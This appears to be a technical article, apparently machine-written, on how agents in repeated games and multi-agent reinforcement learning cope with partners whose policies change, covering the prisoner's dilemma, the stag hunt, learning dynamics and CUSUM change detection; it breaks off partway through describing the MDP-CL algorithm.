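# Cooperating with partners whose policies change during interaction

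## What it means for a partner to change policy

Players in a repeated game, negotiators, robot footballers and programs that share a job often do well only if they adapt their behaviour to one another. A *partner* is any other agent whose actions affect one's own payoff. (Much of the literature uses the word "opponent", even where the two want the same thing.) A *policy*, or strategy, is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed, perhaps with some randomness. An agent may work out a good reply to its partner's policy and then do badly because the partner has switched to a different one. Game theorists study this problem, as do researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn from reward in a shared environment. They usually call it non-stationarity.

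An early example comes from 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play the same game a hundred times. In each round, each player chose to cooperate or defect. Both did better when both cooperated than when both defected, but a player could do even better by defecting while the other cooperated. Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* reports that both players cooperated from round 83 to round 98, and that Player 1 defected in round 99.

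Player 1 had defected regularly earlier on because he resented payoffs that favoured Player 2. Player 2 had retaliated each time on the next move, and wrote in his log, "He's a shady character." He could therefore have seen the defection in round 99 as one more protest, with cooperation to follow. It could also have been a slip, or the start of a lasting change of mind. Or Player 1 might have planned for some time to defect just before the end, when Player 2 would have almost no chance to retaliate. Player 1's notes, in which he worried about starting to defect before Player 2 did, support this last explanation. But Player 2 could not see the notes, and a single defection was consistent with all four.

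### The games

Flood and Dresher's game was a lopsided *prisoner's dilemma*. In the symmetric version each player gets a reward R if both cooperate and a punishment P if both defect. A lone defector gets the temptation T, and a lone cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The order is T > R > P > S, and the usual numbers are 5, 3, 1 and 0. In a single round defection pays more whatever the partner does. The entry on the game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), adds a condition that many researchers impose, R ≥ (T + S)/2. With it, two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns to exploit each other. (Turn-taking here averages 2.5 a round, against 3.)

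The *stag hunt* is a gentler game. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| Own action | Partner's action | Own payoff, prisoner's dilemma | Own payoff, stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate (stag) | cooperate (stag) | 3 | 4 |
| cooperate (stag) | defect (hare) | 0 | 0 |
| defect (hare) | cooperate (stag) | 5 | 3 |
| defect (hare) | defect (hare) | 1 | 3 |

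The stag hunt has two equilibria, outcomes from which neither player gains by changing its action alone: both hunt stag, or both hunt hare. An agent's *best response* is the policy that earns it the most against a given partner policy. Here, hunting stag is the best response only if the partner hunts stag with a probability above 3/4. A small change in the partner's policy can therefore reverse the best response, as when its probability of hunting stag falls from 80% to 70%.

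In a *repeated game* the players face one such table repeatedly, so each can base its actions on earlier rounds. A *stochastic game* has several states, each with its own payoffs, and the players' joint actions affect which state comes next. In *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) treat the repeated game as a stochastic game with one state. They trace the difficulty to the definition of the best response, which depends on the partner's policy. While that policy stays fixed, an agent can average over the partner's actions and treat the partner as part of the environment. For instance, if the partner cooperates at random a quarter of the time, defection in the prisoner's dilemma is worth 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2 a round and cooperation is worth 0.75. These values are valid only while the partner keeps the same policy.

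### A change of action and a change of policy

Two strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma recur throughout the literature. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous action. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. However, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, found that its success depended on the tournaments' design, the criterion of success and the payoffs. *Pavlov* cooperates if both players did the same thing in the previous round and defects if they did different things. It therefore keeps an action that yielded a payoff of 5 or 3 and drops one that yielded 1 or 0, which is why it is also called win-stay, lose-shift.

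A deterministic policy that depends only on the previous round can be written as four entries, one for each possible previous round. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* uses this notation, with 1 for "cooperate" and 0 for "defect". If the entries stand for the previous rounds CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own action first, tit-for-tat is [1, 0, 1, 0] and Pavlov is [1, 0, 0, 1]. There are sixteen such policies.

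In this notation, a partner has changed its policy only if its entries have changed. A tit-for-tat player may cooperate for ten rounds, defect for three and cooperate again in response to its partner's actions, but its four entries stay the same throughout. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call tit-for-tat and Pavlov stationary because both depend on past actions and not on the round number.

A partner's policy can also change without changing its behavior. Suppose a tit-for-tat partner switches to Pavlov during a long run of mutual cooperation. The two policies differ only in what they prescribe after the player's own defection, so the partner keeps cooperating and the other player cannot detect the switch. It matters if the other player defects once and then returns to cooperating. Tit-for-tat would defect for one round and then cooperate again, but Pavlov would keep defecting until the other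 player defected again, because defecting against a cooperator gives it a high payoff.

Even the best response differs between tit-for-tat and Pavlov. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability 0.9 and the partner opens with cooperation. Against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation earns 30 in expectation, alternating defection with cooperation about 26, and constant defection 14. Against Pavlov, constant defection earns about 31 and constant cooperation 30, because Pavlov returns to cooperation after each round of mutual defection. If the partner changed from Pavlov to tit-for-tat, an agent that kept defecting would see its average payoff fall from 3 a round to 1.

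### Drift, switch and replacement

A policy can *drift*, changing a little at a time, or *switch* abruptly from one rule to another. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of learning in changing environments, defines both kinds of change formally. Under gradual change, the difference between the environment at times t and t′ stays below C|t − t′| for some constant C, which limits how fast the environment can change. Under piecewise change, the environment stays constant over an interval, changes abruptly, and then stays constant again.

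*Replacement* means that another partner takes over, between episodes (complete runs of the game) or during one. To a player who cannot see who their partner is, it may look like a switch, but the new partner lacks the old one's memories. For example, if a new tit-for-tat player replaces one that was about to retaliate, the new player starts by cooperating, so the next action is different even though the policy is the same.

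Policy changes also differ in what drives them. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* calls a change passive if it does not depend on what the agent does, active if it does, and hybrid if both sorts occur together. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy robot to show what goes wrong when an agent mistakes active change for passive change. The robot receives a reward of 8 for doing a daily task at a walk and 10 for doing it at a run, but running wears out its motors and lowers the next day's return from both. Walking yields more in the long run, but a method that attributes the decline to outside causes will choose running every day, because running is better on any single day, and so make the damage worse. An agent whose partner has grown less cooperative can make the same mistake. If it treats the partner's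 defections as independent of its own actions and defects in reply, it may worsen the change it is trying to track.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort partners by how much they adapt. They describe a partner by a *policy-generating function*, τ, which takes the history h of observations and returns a policy τ(h). With *no adaptation*, τ returns the same policy for every history. With *slow adaptation*, successive policies stay close, meaning that d(τ(hₜ₊₁), τ(hₜ)) < ε at every round t, for some ε much smaller than 1. *Drastic or abrupt adaptation* covers everything else, so the partner may move to any policy from one round to the next.

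For the distance d they suggest either the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability, or an average Jensen-Shannon distance:

d = (1/|S|) Σₛ √JSD(τₛ(hₜ₊₁) ‖ τₛ(hₜ))

Here S is the set of states, and JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions by measuring how far each is from their average. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that share no action in any state.

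The measure d is a reasonable gauge of how far a policy has moved, but it poorly reflects how much the move lowers the other player's payoff. Changing from tit-for-tat to Pavlov reverses two of four entries and scores 0.5, although nobody could observe the change during mutual cooperation. The stag hunter who slips from 80% to 70% scores only about 0.1, but that change reverses the other player's best response. Small changes also add up. A partner that starts out cooperating 90% of the time and lowers that rate by one percentage point a round counts as slow throughout, but after ninety rounds it always defects.

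The survey then sorts learning algorithms by how they cope with such changes, from the simplest assumptions to the most complicated. Algorithms that *ignore* the problem assume a stationary partner. One that has learned to defect against the random partner described above will keep defecting after that partner switches to tit-for-tat. Algorithms that *forget* replace old observations with recent ones. Those that *respond to target models* prepare for a particular class of partner, such as one that moves at random among tit-for-tat, Pavlov and a bullying strategy, and do poorly against strategies outside that class. Those that *learn models* build a description of the partner as they play, and can reuse it if an old strategy returns, but only if the partner kept that strategy long enough for them to learn it. *Theory of mind* algorithms assume that the partner is also reasoning about them,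 which requires heavy computation. Algorithms later in this order do not necessarily earn higher payoffs.

### Three hard cases

The first is a mistake, in which a partner intends to cooperate but, with some small probability ε, defects instead. If we write the error into the policy ("cooperate with probability 1 − ε"), the defection is one of the actions that the unchanged policy produces. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, using a classification of changing data from Gama and colleagues, likewise list outliers as deviations that require no adaptation.

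A single slip can have lasting effects. After one slip, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting on each other, averaging 2.5 points a round, until another slip either restores cooperation or leaves them both defecting. Two Pavlov players both defect once and then return to cooperation. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), count this ability to correct mistakes as one of Pavlov's two advantages over tit-for-tat; the other is that Pavlov exploits unconditional cooperators. An extreme case is the strategy GRIM, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. One slip by the agent changes every later action of a GRIM partner, even though the partner's policy stays the same.

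A partner might plan from the start to cooperate for 49 rounds and defect from round 50 on. Its rule depends on the round number, so it fails the survey's test for a stationary strategy. Yet the partner follows the same rule throughout, and anyone who knew that rule in advance would see no change of policy in round 50. Both descriptions are accurate, but they differ in whether they allow a policy to depend on the round number.

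Such plans are not unusual. In a prisoner's dilemma of known length, rational players defect in the last round because there are no later rounds for it to affect. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. People seldom follow the argument that far, but they do behave differently in the last few rounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a 1982 result by Kreps and colleagues that if a rational player thinks the other might be playing tit-for-tat, there are equilibria in which both cooperate until close to the end. Through 49 rounds of mutual cooperation, a player with such a plan behaves exactly like a tit-for-tat player, so any suspicion before round 50 has to come from outside the record of play, for example from knowing when the game will end.

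The last case is a learner whose learning rule is fixed. Such a partner might estimate each action's payoff, choose the action with the higher estimate, and after every round move the estimate for that action a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received. In this example, its estimates start at 3 for cooperation and 2 for defection. If the other player defects every time, so that cooperating yields 0, the partner's estimate for cooperation falls to 2.7, 2.43, 2.19 and then 1.97. This is below its estimate for defection, so it defects in the fifth round.

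In the survey's terms, the learner's policy τ(h) changed but its policy-generating function τ did not. Chandak and colleagues use the term *higher-order stationarity* for this kind of assumption, that things change but the way they change is fixed. The example has features of both drift and switch, since the estimates changed gradually while the action switched from cooperation to defection in a single round. (It switched back in the sixth round, because defecting against a defector yielded only 1 and lowered the estimate for defection to 1.9.) The change was active, because the other player's defections caused it. Someone who knew the learning rule could have predicted the round in which it would happen, or prevented it. When both players learn, each reacts to the other's changes, and cooperation often breaks down.

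### One long policy or several short ones

We can redescribe any switching policy as a single stationary one. Suppose a partner follows policy A for 49 rounds and policy B afterwards. Let policy C do what A would do if the history is shorter than 49 rounds, and what B would do otherwise. C never changes, and it produces the same actions as the partner.

A single policy C can also describe more complicated switches from policy A to policy B. If the switch comes at random, C mixes A and B according to the probability, given the history, that the switch has already happened. If one's own defection triggers the switch, the history contains that defection, so C can respond to it. C can even cover a partner being replaced, provided that it describes whoever fills the role and not a particular individual. For a learner, combining the learning rule with the policies it generates gives a single map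 from histories to actions. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* states the general result for decision problems whose rewards or transitions change, which is that adding time to the state, as a variable the agent cannot observe, makes the problem stationary but only partially observable. So one can say whether a partner changed policy only after specifying what a policy may depend on.

The distinction is still useful, mainly because data are scarce. By the start of round 50, two players with two actions each could have produced any of 4⁴⁹ histories, about 3 × 10²⁹. A policy over full histories needs an entry for each one. In a single game, an agent never meets the same history twice, so it cannot learn from experience what its partner does after that history. A policy that depends only on the previous round has four entries, and the agent may see each of them many times. Two such policies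 and the round when the partner switches between them make nine numbers, which an agent may be able to estimate.

Chandak and colleagues object to the single long description on similar grounds. Methods for one unbroken stream of experience generally assume that every state can recur, but some cannot. In their example of automated healthcare, nobody can revisit past years. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* calls the redescribed problem "unwieldy" because it may depend on an unlimited stretch of history, but also notes that the larger system has well-defined long-run behaviour, which lets an agent grow more certain about the future. An agent that assumes only slow or piecewise change always takes a local view. If a partner alternates between two policies on a regular schedule, the agent should learn the schedule rather than be surprised by every switch.

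Whether a partner counts as changing policy depends on the observing agent's memory as well as its data. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) defines non-stationarity relative to a particular agent and what it can retain, so the same environment may be non-stationary for one agent and stationary for another. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that an agent of limited capacity has reason to keep learning even in an environment that never changes. An unlimited agent would settle on a fixed quantity, while a limited one does better to track its latest observations. On this view, the partner that planned to defect in round 50 changes policy for an agent that remembers only the previous round, but not for one that counts rounds and knows the plan.

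An agent can also see change where there is none. In a later series of pilot experiments, *The Influence of Environmental Non-Stationarity in a Sequential Decision-Making Experiment*, Flood studied people who believed that a constant situation was changing. His results suggest that they searched more among the poorer options. An agent that treats every slip as a new policy is likely to do the same and keep retesting replies that it already has good reason to think are worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a test may well be a defection, and a tit-for-tat partner will defect in return.

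## How learning partners destabilise cooperation

The simplest way to train an agent among other agents is to ignore the fact that they are agents. An *independent learner* runs an algorithm designed for a single agent and treats its partner's behaviour as part of the environment. The usual algorithm is Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward it will get if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. After each step, which brings a reward r and a new state s′, it works out a target y, equal to r plus γ times its highest estimate for any action in s′. It then moves the old estimate part of the way towards y:

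Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·y

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor γ sets the weight of later rewards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes *explores* by acting at random.

According to Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, these estimates provably converge to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, the learning rates are suitable, and the environment is stationary. In a stationary environment, an action taken in a given state always has the same chances of leading to each reward and next state. A partner that is learning violates the stationarity condition.

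In the earlier stag hunt, the payoffs were 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare and 0 for a failed stag hunt. If the partner hunts stag 90% of the time, Stag is worth an average of 3.6 a round, and the learner's estimate will settle there. If the partner then learns to hunt stag only 60% of the time, the correct value falls to 2.4. An agent that had averaged its rewards over 1,000 rounds of Stag would need another 1,000 before its estimate fell to 3, the value of Hare. A constant learning rate would let it react sooner, but its estimate would never settle, even with a fixed partner.

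Learning can still succeed without the guarantee. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) note in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that independent Q-learning often works well in practice, provided each agent can gradually track the others.

### Old data about old partners

Tracking a learning partner is harder with deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network and trains it on random samples from a *replay memory* of past experience. Much of that memory comes from a policy the partner no longer follows. Suppose the partner hunted stag 90% of the time during the first half of the memory and 60% of the time during the second half. Averaged over the whole memory, Stag appears to be worth 3, the same as Hare, although it is now worth only 2.4.

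Foerster and colleagues tried two remedies. One gave more weight to a stored experience if the partners' current policies made their recorded actions more likely. The other added a "fingerprint" to each agent's input, consisting of the training iteration and exploration rate at the time, so the network could learn different values for different stages of its partners' training.

They tested both remedies in the video game StarCraft, where three or five marines, each controlled by its own agent, fought an equal number of enemies. Even uncorrected replay did better than no replay. The fingerprint greatly improved networks that had no memory of earlier steps, while reweighting helped them only slightly. Networks with memory gained less, and in the three-marine game they gained nothing from either remedy. Their memory of teammates' moves already let them distinguish experiences from early in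 training, when those moves were erratic.

This problem is now somewhat dated, because many later systems use methods such as PPO, which train on recent play and then discard it. The fingerprint also has limited use outside joint training. It requires knowing how far the partner's training has progressed, and it would not reveal a policy change during an episode.

### The stag hunt threshold

Fresh data still leave an agent with a partner that keeps moving. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, argue that this alone can destroy cooperation. They analyse a stag hunt with payoffs r_c for a shared stag, r_h for a hare and r_s for hunting stag alone, where r_c > r_h > r_s. If the partner hunts stag with probability q, Stag earns on average

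q·r_c + (1 − q)·r_s = r_s + q(r_c − r_s)

Hare always earns r_h. Setting the two equal gives the threshold

p* = (r_h − r_s)/(r_c − r_s)

With payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, this threshold is the 3/4 found earlier. Stag earns 3.2 on average against a partner who plays it 80% of the time and 2.8 against one who plays it 70% of the time.

The reward from Stag is also noisy. It is r_c with probability q and r_s otherwise, so its variance is q(1 − q)(r_c − r_s)². At q = 0.8 the variance is 2.56 and the standard deviation is 1.6, eight times Stag's average advantage of 0.2. The agent would have to average about 64 rounds of Stag to reduce the typical error in its estimate to the size of that advantage. Closer to the threshold, the advantage shrinks towards zero while the noise stays large, so the agent finds it hardest to tell there which action is better.

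Ganguly and colleagues conclude that cooperation decays exponentially and, once it falls below the threshold, collapses "irreversibly". Their formula for the agent's probability of hunting stag is

p(t) ≈ p* + m·e^(−λδt)

where m is the starting margin above the threshold, δ is the partner's exploration rate and λ is a positive constant. But this formula never crosses the threshold. An agent that starts at 0.80 falls to 0.775, then to 0.7625, and so on, always staying above 0.75.

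The average learning step would not take the agent across the threshold either. While the partner hunts stag more than 75% of the time, Stag earns more than Hare, so learning on average makes the agent hunt stag more often. When two such agents learn together, the average step moves them away from the threshold whichever side they are on, so something else has to move them across it.

### What carries learners across

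Exploration can destabilise cooperation by changing the partner's average behaviour. If a partner would otherwise hunt stag 80% of the time but acts at random in a fraction δ of rounds, it hunts stag with probability 0.8 − 0.3δ, which falls below 0.75 once δ exceeds one sixth.

Chance can also do it, since a run of bad luck may make Stag look worse than it is. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, work out how often this happens to Q-learners that update on batches of B rounds. Within each regime, learning pulls the gap between the two estimates, Q(stag) − Q(hare), towards a stable value, while sampling noise proportional to 1/√B pushes it around. The learners change regime when the noise pushes the gap through zero. The expected wait grows roughly as

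exp[B·G²/(α·σ²)]

where G is the distance from the stable value to zero and σ² measures the noise. Small batches therefore make crossings much more frequent, in either direction. In simulations with payoffs of 4 for a shared stag, 2 for a hare while the partner hunts stag, 1 for a hare each and 0 for a failed stag hunt, learners that started out hunting hare moved to stag sooner when their batches were smaller.

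For the game with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, the formula gives a G²/σ² of 0.80 for stag and 0.52 for hare when the learners explore in 10% of rounds, so stag hunting lasts longer. At 20% exploration, the values are 0.23 and 0.47, and hare hunting lasts longer. Stag hunting has the advantage at 10% because a pair that hunts stag tries it constantly and so estimates its value accurately, while a pair that hunts hare rarely tries stag and can be misled into cooperating by a few lucky rounds. More exploration removes this advantage because the partner more often fails to join a stag hunt, which makes the reward from stag lower on average and more variable.

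So collapse can be reversible, though two features of this analysis make recovery easier. Geng and colleagues assume that the agent plays against a copy of itself, so both switch to stag together. With separate learners, the first to switch would earn 0 until the other followed. The learners in Geng and colleagues' analysis also never stop exploring. Ganguly and colleagues study policy-gradient learners, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. If such a learner almost stops hunting stag, it rarely gets the evidence that would lead it to hunt stag again, so its collapse may be nearly permanent.

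### Risk aversion makes it worse

One might hope to protect an agent from an unpredictable partner by making it cautious. Ganguly and colleagues argue that caution about rewards has the opposite effect, because Stag is the risky action and Hare is the safe one. They model a cautious agent as one that values an action at its average reward minus β standard deviations. Such an agent is indifferent between Stag and Hare when

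r_s + qΔ − β√(q(1 − q))·Δ = r_h, where Δ = r_c − r_s

They give the new threshold as p* + β√(p*(1 − p*))/Δ. However, dividing the condition by Δ gives q − β√(q(1 − q)) = p*, so for small β the threshold is about

p* + β√(p*(1 − p*))

with no division by Δ. A change of units confirms this. Multiplying every payoff by ten should not affect the agent's choice, since averages and standard deviations both grow tenfold, yet in the published formula the effect of caution would shrink to a tenth.

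The correction strengthens their conclusion in any game where Δ is greater than 1. With payoffs of 4, 3 and 0 and β = 0.5, the published formula gives a threshold of 0.80, but the exact threshold is 0.90. (At that point Stag earns 3.6 on average with a standard deviation of 1.2, and 3.6 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 3.) A cautious agent would therefore give up on a partner who hunts stag 85% of the time, although Stag still earns 3.4 on average, more than the 3 from Hare.

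### The trust factor

Their remedy leaves the rewards alone and makes the agent learn less from them when its partner is unpredictable. The agent keeps a running average p̂ of how often the partner hunts stag and computes a *trust factor*:

τ = 1/(1 + β·p̂(1 − p̂))

A policy-gradient learner normally changes an action's probability in proportion to the difference between the reward and a baseline b, here the average of recent rewards. The new algorithm, RATTL, multiplies this difference by τ after Stag and leaves it unchanged after Hare. With β = 1 and p̂ = 0.8, τ is 0.86, so a failed stag hunt with a baseline of 3 counts as a loss of 2.6 instead of 3. RATTL can also raise β when rewards fall. Unlike methods that predict how a partner will learn, it needs only the partner's observed actions.

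Ganguly and colleagues claim that this lowers the threshold to about p* − β·p*(1 − p*)/Δ. But the trust factor shrinks good news about Stag as well as bad news. By their own condition, the average update favours Stag when b + τ(Q − b) > r_h, where Q is the average reward from Stag. Solving this for small β gives a threshold of about

p* − (b − r_h)·β·p*(1 − p*)/Δ

The two formulas agree only if the baseline exceeds the value of a hare by exactly one unit. The threshold does not move if the baseline equals that value, and it rises if the baseline is lower.

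In the game with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, an agent that has been hunting stag with a partner who joins in 90% of the time has a baseline of 3.6, and with β = 1 its threshold falls from 0.75 to about 0.72. If the partner drops to 70%, the baseline gradually falls towards 2.8 and the benefit disappears. The trust factor may therefore protect cooperation during a short drop in the partner's reliability, but not a long one. The paper's numerical predictions also look too optimistic. For a stag hunt with payoffs of 5, 2 and −5, it lists a new threshold of 0.58, but its formula gives 0.68.

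The experiments compared RATTL with ordinary PPO over 3,000 training episodes. The partner drew its probability of hunting stag at random at every step. With β = 1, RATTL settled on stag, while PPO hunted stag about 63% of the time. With β = −1, which enlarges the updates instead of shrinking them, the agent settled on hare. A further test added noise to the partner's strategy:

| Agent | Share of stag | Welfare ratio, noise 0.5 | Welfare ratio, noise 1.0 |
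|---|---|---|---|
| RATTL, β = 1 | above 92% | 2.86 | 2.88 |
| PPO | about 75% | 2.53 | 2.51 |
| RATTL, β = −1 | about 10% | 1.16 | 1.27 |

The welfare ratio divides the pair's joint payoff by what the pair would get if the agent always hunted hare.

These results provide little evidence about learning partners, because the partner in the experiments never learned. A partner that draws a fresh probability from the same distribution at every step behaves exactly like one with a fixed random policy, so it is stationary. Hunting stag with such a partner may also be unwise. If the draws favour neither action, the partner hunts stag half the time. In the game with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, always hunting stag instead of hare would then raise the pair's total from 4.5 to 5.5 but cut the agent's own payoff from 3 to 2.

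Another experiment seems to contradict the main one. Over 200 episodes with 40% partner noise, agents with β = 1 and β = 2 fell to about 50% cooperation, while risk-neutral agents stayed above 90%. The paper calls β = 1 "risk-seeking" in the main experiment and "risk-averse" in this one, so β may represent caution about rewards here. If so, the result supports the argument that this caution backfires. Either way, the risk-neutral agents' cooperation did not collapse, although the theory predicts that it should.

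### Exploration among 900 learners

Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied partners that learn. They placed 900 agents on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Each player scored 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector scored 1 + D and the cooperator scored −D. All agents shared one deep Q-network (DQN), whose only inputs were the latest actions of the agent and its neighbours. They varied D and the amount of exploration early in training, ran 30 random seeds per setting, and measured cooperation after learning had stopped.

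Cooperation fell steadily as either exploration or D increased. At D = 0.25 it stayed fairly high under weak exploration and then declined. Larger networks, larger replay memories and different optimisers changed the level of cooperation but did not prevent the decline. Every setting used the same low level of randomness in the final measurement, so the damage must have occurred during training. (An extra test meant to remove randomness altogether set the exploration temperature to 1, which under the paper's own formula makes actions more random.)

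This result mixes two causes, because each agent's partners were changing and every update to their shared network changed all 900 policies at once. To separate them, Weng and Lee randomly divided the agents into ten groups, each with its own network. With one network, more exploration steadily lowered the highest D at which cooperation survived. With ten, this limit fell at first and then partly recovered as exploration increased. Since partners learned and explored in both versions, the recovery suggests that sharing one network caused some of the damage at high exploration.

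But the ten-network version cooperated so much less overall that Weng and Lee had to define survival as 15% cooperation, compared with 55% for the single network. Sharing a network may therefore have increased cooperation as well as making it more fragile, since an update that makes one agent more cooperative does the same to its partners. Each of the ten networks also learned from only a tenth of the agents, which alone could have lowered cooperation.

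A test that kept the single network but added the exploration level and a measure of training progress to its input, much like the 2017 fingerprint, provides better evidence on partner change. Either signal alone helped only in some settings. With both, cooperation no longer declined as exploration increased. Some of the loss was therefore probably due to the network having no input that showed which stage of learning its partners were in. The size of this effect is unknown because the study included neither 900 separate networks nor a learner among partners with fixed policies.

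In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) simulated pairs of Q-learners playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma with no sharing between them. Each learner remembered only the previous round. Neither ever stopped learning or exploring, so the pair kept moving between strategies. The researchers ran 13,680 combinations of settings for 200 million rounds each, from ten starting points, and measured how much time the pairs spent in each strategy.

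In many settings the pairs spent most of their time in cooperative strategies, chiefly Pavlov. Meylahn and Schäfer predicted which settings these would be by comparing how easily noise could move pairs away from Pavlov and from constant defection. Their rule scored about 0.95 at predicting whether both players would defect in most rounds, on a scale where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5. It scored only 0.6 to 0.7 for mutual cooperation, partly because one player often cooperated while the other defected.

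Their rule also indicates that exploration can harm cooperation even when the agents don't share a network. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it predicts that defection will dominate however much the agents value the future. If mutual cooperation pays 4 instead of 3 and the agents explore in 10% of rounds, cooperation should dominate once the discount factor exceeds about 0.85. At 20% exploration, no discount factor is high enough. The effect may differ in other games. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) reports that exploration can help when the players' actions also change the state of the game.

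## Detecting that a partner has switched

An agent that detects its partner's switch can discard its outdated data at once, instead of waiting for new rewards to outweigh old ones. But the detector may respond late, so that the agent keeps responding to a policy its partner has abandoned, or it may raise a false alarm, so that the agent discards a good model because of a few mistakes by the partner. Reacting to weaker evidence shortens the delay but produces more false alarms.

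False alarms can substantially reduce an agent's payoff. Suppose an agent responds to each alarm with 25 rounds of random play to relearn its partner's policy. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, random play against tit-for-tat averages 2.25 a round instead of 3, so each false alarm loses the agent about 19 points. Against GRIM, random play would end cooperation permanently. A partner can also provoke a false alarm by faking a switch.

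### The cumulative-sum test

The standard detector is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Flynn and Yoo (2019), in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*, set out its rule. The detector keeps a score Z, which starts at zero, and updates it after each observation x:

Z ← max{0, Z + ln[f₁(x)/f₀(x)]}

Here f₀(x) is the probability of x under the old policy and f₁(x) is its probability under the new one. The detector raises an alarm when Z reaches a threshold h.

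If a partner's cooperation rate falls from 0.9 to 0.6, a defection is four times as likely under the new policy (0.4 against 0.1), so each defection adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the score. A cooperation is two thirds as likely, so each one subtracts 0.41, the size of ln(2/3), though the score cannot fall below 0. If the partner cooperates, defects, cooperates and then defects three times, the score goes 0, 1.39, 0.98, 2.37, 3.75, 5.14. With a threshold of 4, the alarm comes in the sixth round.

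Before the switch, the score falls by an average of 0.226 a round, but the floor keeps it near zero. Without the floor, a long run of cooperation would push the score far below zero, and the partner would have to defect many times to bring it back. After the switch, the score rises by an average of 0.311 a round. This number is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies, which measures how much evidence each round supplies.

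Dividing the threshold by 0.311 gives a rough estimate of the delay. For false alarms, Flynn and Yoo give a lower bound: the average wait for one is at least e^h rounds. Working through the possible paths of the score gives more accurate figures:

| Threshold | Delay, rough estimate | Delay, calculated | Wait for a false alarm, lower bound | Wait for a false alarm, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
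| 4 | 13 rounds | 12 | 55 rounds | about 450 |
| 7 | 23 rounds | 22 | 1,100 rounds | about 10,000 |

The delay estimates are good, but the bound on false alarms is very conservative. Raising the threshold by 1 adds about three rounds of delay and makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, an agent that keeps hunting stag with a partner who does so 60% of the time loses 0.6 points a round compared with hunting hare. Raising the threshold from 4 to 7 therefore loses the agent about 6 points per real switch, which is small if a false alarm loses it 19.

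When false alarms must be very rare, no detector can do much better than CUSUM. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) gives the classical result that if false alarms are γ rounds apart on average and γ is large, the detection delay cannot fall below about ln γ divided by the divergence. CUSUM approaches this limit as γ grows. The limit is inaccurate for short games. For γ = 450, it gives a delay of 20 rounds, but CUSUM needs only 12.

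CUSUM also requires knowing both policies in advance. The detector in the example is built for a drop from 90% to 60% cooperation, and its score rises on average only if the partner's cooperation rate falls below about 77%. If the partner drops to 80% instead, the score still drifts downwards on average, and only a chance cluster of defections will trigger the alarm. A detector built for a drop to 80% would work, but it would take roughly 90 rounds to detect the change because the divergence between 90% and 80% is only 0.044.

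Flynn and Yoo's algorithm needs only observations from before the change. It uses a similarity measure to compare new observations with old ones, and subtracts a constant so that the score falls while nothing has changed. In their example, the spread of the data doubled at step 200. Ordinary CUSUM, which was given the distributions before and after the change, detected it at step 212, and their algorithm detected it at step 225.

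A poor statistical model can greatly delay detection. Itkin tested detectors for the moment when a language model starts to make things up. The theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A CUSUM detector with a badly fitting model took 41 tokens. A neural network took 11 to 13 tokens on the cases it caught, but it missed more than two thirds of all cases. Itkin attributes most of the network's shortfall to its score, which captured less than a quarter of the information in the data.

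### Comparing models: MDP-CL

An agent that meets an unfamiliar partner has to learn the old policy before it can notice that policy's end. MDP-CL, which Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2016) describe in *An exploration strategy for non-stationary opponents*, does so with a *Markov decision process* (MDP). This is a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. In the prisoner's dilemma the state can be both players' last actions. The algorithm works as follows:

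1. For w rounds the agent acts at random and counts what follows each action in each state. If it cooperated ten times after mutual defection and the partner defected in eight of those rounds, the model gives the partner an 80% chance of defecting there.
2. The agent computes the best policy against this model and starts to play it.
3. Meanwhile it learns a second model from the later rounds, and every w rounds it compares the two.
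4. If they differ by more than a threshold κ, it discards both and returns to random play. Otherwise it keeps its policy.

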